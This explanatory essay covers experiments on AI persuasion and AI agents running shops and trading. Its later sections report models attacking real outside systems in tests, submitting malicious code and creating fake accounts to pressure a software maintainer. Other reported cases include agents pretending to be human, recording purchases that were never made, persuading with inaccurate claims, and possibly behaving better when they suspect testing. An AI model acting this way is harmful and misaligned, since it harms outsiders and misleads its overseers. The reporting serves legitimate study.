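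The opposing argument is that people also learn a lot from reading, and that text describes many attempts to influence people, often with the results. Trial transcripts end in verdicts, and people arguing on web forums occasionally admit that they have changed their minds. If enough hosts have written about telling a friend who is always late to come to dinner earlier than the other guests, a model can learn how that usually turns out without having tried it.

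These records aren't experiments, though. People choose whom to argue with, and most failed arguments end without anyone writing that they failed. A model with little social skill might also persuade people just by knowing more than they do.

### A trial with 77,000 people

Randomised experiments can test these arguments. The largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model for about nine minutes. The effects below are in points on that scale, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

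A conversation with GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by about 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. The table shows how much various changes added to the effect of a conversation.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A program that picks the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.3 |
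| The same program, with leading companies' assistants | 0.6 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but the change made more difference than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

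The program that picks replies is the closest thing in the study to practice. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. It raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So practice helped weak models considerably but added little to the best assistants, which were already persuasive. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations made no clear difference.

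Practice is also fairly cheap. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. Paying people £12 an hour for that time would cost roughly £100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

### Elections and conspiracy theories

Lin and colleagues tested whether models could persuade voters before three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

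Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced double-digit effects. The effects may have been smaller in the American presidential election because most people had already heard a lot about both candidates. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

Costello and colleagues found that talking to a model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, which ought to be harder to change because believers have often spent years defending them. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by models, Jones and Bergen (2024) call the effect large compared with other attempts to reduce such beliefs, which tend to fail. They also point out that the study didn't compare the model with human persuaders, so it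 couldn't show whether a patient, well-informed person would have done as well.

### Debaters and canvassers

The best comparison with people came a year later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Models and several kinds of people argued for the same ten British policies in text conversations with strangers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

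The human persuaders were competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held roughly 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers.

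| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies, which didn't include the canvassers, was demonstrably more persuasive than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person came from.

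These results count against the argument from lack of practice. The canvassers had far more practice than anyone else, but did about as well as the tournament's best amateurs. Their experience was presumably mostly in talking, though, which is different from typing to a stranger. The debaters' coaching also gave them the feedback that text is supposed to lack. Over eight hours, they saw how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written in their place. They improved by about one point on average, too little to distinguish from chance.

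### Facts or insight?

The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of about the debaters' length and made it wait about as long before sending them, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Even then, the AI may have needed slightly more words. Its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it wrote roughly 350 words in total while they wrote roughly 280. A model trained mainly on text seems to argue about as well as a champion debater, and to be more persuasive than her by saying far more.

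The unrestricted AI stated more facts, or at least things that sounded like facts. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. That doesn't prove that the claims made the groups persuasive, since they differed in other ways too. But the restriction lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them. Lin and colleagues also found that a model became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

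Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to separate insight into the listener from general persuasiveness. In the game, a persuader tries to get someone to choose a particular one of three proposals. For example, you might want a councillor to choose route A for a bypass. She prefers C because she is missing several facts, and she would choose B if she knew them all. She will choose A only if you tell her some facts and leave out others, and the right selection depends on what she cares about and already knows.

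The target in the first version was a simple program that answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and ignored every appeal except relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 did extremely well when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well either way.

Then people took the target's place, first playing an assigned role and later giving their own opinions. o3 persuaded more of them than human persuaders did, although the difference was clear only when o3 could see information about the target. People respond to a fluent, confident case even if it isn't quite the one they needed. So o3 could be persuasive without being good at finding out what someone thinks. o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may ask better questions.

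### Does it help to know the person?

If models persuaded people mainly through insight into them, personal information about the reader should make their messages much more persuasive. Early results suggested that it did. In experiments with 1,788 people, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than messages that weren't matched (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*).

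The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. GPT-4 with this information was clearly more persuasive than human opponents without it. The information did not measurably help human opponents.

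The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the information than without it, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) after finding a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the information raised the odds of greater agreement by 49%, but the plausible range runs from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. Without the information, GPT-4 wasn't clearly more persuasive than people. This fits the later finding that AI loses its advantage when it has to be brief, because GPT-4's instructions limited it to a sentence or two at each stage.

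Other results are mixed or negative. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money for charity in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones.

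The British trial gives the most precise estimate because it was the largest. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and others were also trained using nine facts about the participant's background. Using this information added an average of 0.4 points to an 8.5-point effect, according to the version accepted by *Science*. No method added more than one point.

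*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that asking which kind of tailoring works best, and by how much, is more useful than asking whether tailoring works. A model with personal information can ignore it, so in principle it should never be less persuasive than a model without it. But the best method so far may not be very good, and tailoring might add so little for several reasons.

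Personal information about someone may not help a model much. When Park and colleagues simulated individuals, predictions based on demographic facts were barely better than guessing the most common answer, and there is no reason to expect such facts to be more useful for choosing arguments. A model also learns about a person from her replies, so it can respond to her particular worries without a profile.

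A model that makes many claims also has less need to know whom it is talking to. Suppose half of a town's residents would support a bypass if they heard that it would make their street quieter, and the other half if they heard that it would cut ambulance times. A campaigner with time for only one argument needs to know which kind of resident they are talking to, but a model can make both arguments and add thirty more in case neither works. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation of why more claims persuade more people, though their data can't distinguish it from others, such as people taking a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

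So the success of these models suggests general knowledge about people, but it is poor evidence that they understand the individuals they talk to. The restricted AI matched world-class debaters using messages of similar length, which it couldn't have done without a good idea of which arguments most people find convincing.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the models' factual claims were wrong. In the British trial, a model with web access rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining every advantage they tested would move people by 16 points on average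 and make 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

David Rand, who worked on both the British trial and the election experiments, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. The falsehoods don't seem to make it more persuasive. When the researchers told a large version of Llama to make things up, it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

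In the election experiments, most claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-wing candidates made more claims that were inaccurate in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai note that the models had instructions to stick to the facts.

In the contest with debaters and canvassers, some newer models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied, and listeners felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

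### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's answer to a survey question is easier than getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Talking to a model about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

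The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations in the first study and 0.18 across eight sets of instructions in the second. These are too few comparisons to rule out a moderate correlation, but the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and produced the fewest signatures. Models mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, while most of the extra signatures came from people who were already sympathetic. Sympathetic people may sign simply because someone asks, without needing the reasons an unconvinced person might.

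So a model that wins arguments may not also be good at getting people to act. The last study in the contest with professional canvassers tested this directly. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for over seven years. Compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by 21 pence. Claude had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, so facts can help when they bear directly on the action. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

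A pound is not much money, especially to someone who received it minutes earlier. The canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces. All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation, and most voters would probably quit an unpaid one before reading thirty-seven claims. The human and AI persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do much better than either.

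The effects also fade. In the British trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the contest with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Claude's effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. Nobody knows yet whether a campaign or companion app could sustain the effects through regular conversations.

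### Passing for a person

Persuading someone over several months might require a model to keep sounding human, which is a different skill from making a persuasive argument. The usual measure is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell a program from a person. Jones and Bergen report in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that some language models could pass.

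Models don't always sound human. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times in four, but correctly identified human opponents only 52% of the time. A short test also can't show whether a model would seem human to someone who wrote to it every day for a year.

Seeming human doesn't appear to matter much for changing opinions. Lin and colleagues told voters they were talking to an AI, and the AI still persuaded them. In an experiment described by Waldron, a model's arguments weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the arguments came from a human expert, so the effect didn't depend on trust in AI either. When Hackenburg and colleagues made models write short messages at human speed, people rated the models as more human but changed their minds less.

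## What happens when models deal with real people and organisations?

In the persuasion trials, a model had one conversation with each stranger, lasting a few minutes. A shopkeeper deals with the same customers for months and has to remember what they ordered, notice when they are joking and keep the promises she made last week. Since 2025, a few companies have given models jobs like this and published what went wrong.

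### A shop in the lunchroom

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on the office messaging system. It emailed Andon Labs when it needed someone to restock the shelves.

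Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when someone wanted a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for help with harmful substances. But it lost money. One employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal. Others then wanted metal cubes, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's worst loss came when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

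Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and it let other people use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Another employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

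For two days, Claudius also acted as if it were human. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting at which someone had explained its behaviour as a prank. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this.

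### What changed in the second phase

A follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the shop improved. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. Claudius got a customer database, a browser for comparing suppliers, a way to collect payment before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The shop then rarely lost money over a week, and it opened branches in New York and London.

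According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive and told Claudius to report to it. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model, so they had many of the same weaknesses.

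The models, tools and instructions all changed during this phase, so the results can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits no matter who ran the shop.

Claudius and Cash were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of a large quantity of onions for January, until an employee told them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed sending the thieves a demand for payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who reported the thefts a job as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

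### Bigger shops and a newsroom

By June 2026, Andon Labs thought the vending business was nearly solved. Its chief executive, Lukas Petersson, said he didn't think people could do much better than AI agents (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He also said that agents do worse as a business gets more complicated.

The company's larger experiments had similar results. In San Francisco, it gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna also made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large orders for things the shop didn't need.

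Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on Mona, the agent that manages its café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, which the staff thought would make them explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

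Another agent, Vendo, bought conference supplies for about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune*, who tried to trick it from the start. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior colleagues. But it struggled with ordinary work. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived just in time. The episode shows what kinds of mistakes to expect, but Lichtenberg doesn't report what share of the orders Vendo got right, so we can't tell how common those mistakes are.

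### Trading for sixty-nine people

There is better data on agents that trade on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents bargained with each other without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, selling roughly a third of the more than 500 items listed, though nobody knows how many the owners would have sold by themselves. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

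Anthropic ran the market four times, and the employees exchanged goods according to the results of only one run. In two of the others, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price in the market was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

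Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction. The choice of model mattered more than the owner's instructions about tactics.

One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste correctly, but the purchase was no use to him. While arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, another agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

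Project Deal tests whether agents can find out what people want and bargain for it, but they bargained only with other agents. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, so nobody had much reason to cheat, and a seller who did would be harder to bargain with.

### Attacks on people outside the test

Two investigations from 2026 describe behaviour more serious than a purchasing mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the usual safeguards. When the intended approach failed, the model wrongly treated an outside software project as part of the exercise.

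*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused both before and after the fake accounts appeared, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), and no real-world harm resulted. The model had applied the common knowledge that people trust something more when others vouch for it. But unlike participants in persuasion trials, the maintainer had good reason to be suspicious and was not paid to listen.

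In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation. They added up to 16 statements to the model's notes, suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In some replays they let the model carry on, and in others they asked it about the maintainer. After about four added statements, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the exercise. But it went on attacking just as often, including in every replay with all 16 statements. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

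Five of the six other models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would do harm. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to attack an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while six other models did so in 8% or fewer. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

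Anthropic's replays suggest that telling a model about harm to real people works better before an attack begins than during it. Infobae reports that a warning added beforehand cut the share of replays in which Mythos 5 started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, or 5% if the researchers inserted explicit proof that the people were real. Anthropic calls this momentum, because the model's notes on its progress made the plan look sound. Järviniemi and colleagues added their statements when their model was about to submit its code and already had a plan, which may be why the same sort of information had so little effect. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that three other models started the attack in between 0% and 13% of similar replays.

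Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked because they believed everything was simulated. After a closer look, it decided that they had discounted good evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

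The models went wrong in different ways. Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name. When researchers replayed that case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so stopping may have been luck.

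The test conditions were unusual. AISI says that the versions it tested aren't commercially available and that its test design partly caused the behaviour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to attack anything.

### Why the agents failed

Of these failures, only a failure to understand people is direct evidence against the idea that a model can learn psychology from text. A good way to check for this kind of failure is to ask a fresh copy of the model about the same situation. If the copy identifies the problem, the agent had the necessary knowledge and failed for another reason.

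Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence, but misjudged its situation while trying to finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its clearly invalid arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that would let it continue.

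In the replays where Mythos 5 said an attack would harm someone and then attacked, it didn't act on what it knew, like the models that knew Mary hadn't seen the mould. The case of Mona's tomatoes is probably another example of this, since a current model could presumably say what canned tomatoes do to a sandwich.

Claudius's discounts look more like eagerness to please than a failure to understand, because it agreed that a staff discount made no sense when nearly all its customers were staff. Anthropic suspects that training to be helpful made its agents run the business like a friend who wants to be nice. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't compare Claudius with a version that had less of this training. Eagerness also can't explain why Claudius didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. It said it would keep the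 request in mind, although accepting would have pleased the customer and made a large profit.

Vendo's orders went missing because the model lost track of them, and losing track may also explain why Claudius invented a payment account and told customers to use it. Claudius had to rely on notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. A person with the same notes and no other memory of the shop would also have trouble.

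In the few remaining cases, an agent may have misunderstood people. When the staff were choosing a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that a whole section of the company had voted for this, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then proposed "Big Mihir" instead, and Claudius announced that Mihir was now the actual chief executive. Most people who had worked in that office for a week would have recognised the joke. But a tendency to please people might also explain the mistake, and nobody seems to have checked by asking a fresh copy of the model whether the story was believable.

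Someone who agrees with Ryle could object to this way of sorting the failures. If skill is different from knowing facts, you would expect a program that has learned mostly by reading to be able to say what to do and still not do it. The improvement in newer models partly supports this objection. Anthropic found that more training on how to behave made models' reasoning less biased, and such training is a kind of practice rather than more reading. But later training may also have caused some of the failures. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though their evidence is indirect, and Anthropic looked for a single cause and didn't find one.

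### What practice with people could add

These agents lacked some facts that weren't in any text they could have read, for example that a certain café has no stove, or that the man in accounts always asks for a discount but doesn't mind being refused. An agent can learn such facts on the job and write them down, without any change to the model.

An agent can also experiment, which a reader can't. Suppose an agent runs a shop that buys cans for $1 each and sells 40 a week at $2.50, for a profit of $60. It raises the price to $3 and sells 34, for a profit of $68. After a few weeks of this, the agent knows something about how its customers respond to prices that it couldn't have learned from sales at $2.50 alone. Claudius hardly used this opportunity. In its first month, it raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit.

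Pricing is an easy case because the feedback is quick and numerical. It may take months to tell whether Luna hired the right people. A customer who takes offence usually stops coming without explaining why.

Feedback on trust is rare as well as slow. Suppose one customer in 500 will cheat a shop out of $1,000, and checking a customer's story costs $3. Checking 500 customers would cost $1,500 to prevent a $1,000 loss, so it isn't worth it. If the cheat would take $5,000, it is. But in both cases, an agent that trusts everyone will probably serve its first 300 customers without being cheated, so it can't learn from them whether checking is worthwhile.

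Models trained on people's reactions can also learn the wrong lesson. Customers like free tungsten cubes, so an AI shopkeeper trained on their ratings would give away more of them. In Project Deal, people rated Haiku's deals 4.06 for fairness and Opus's 4.05, although Haiku got them worse prices. Training on those ratings would have taught Haiku almost nothing about bargaining. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's deals.

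Developers get misleading feedback too. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release and found no sign that it would behave as badly as it did. Newer Claude models do much better in the simulated scenarios, but they also suspect more often that someone is testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if the models thought nobody was checking.
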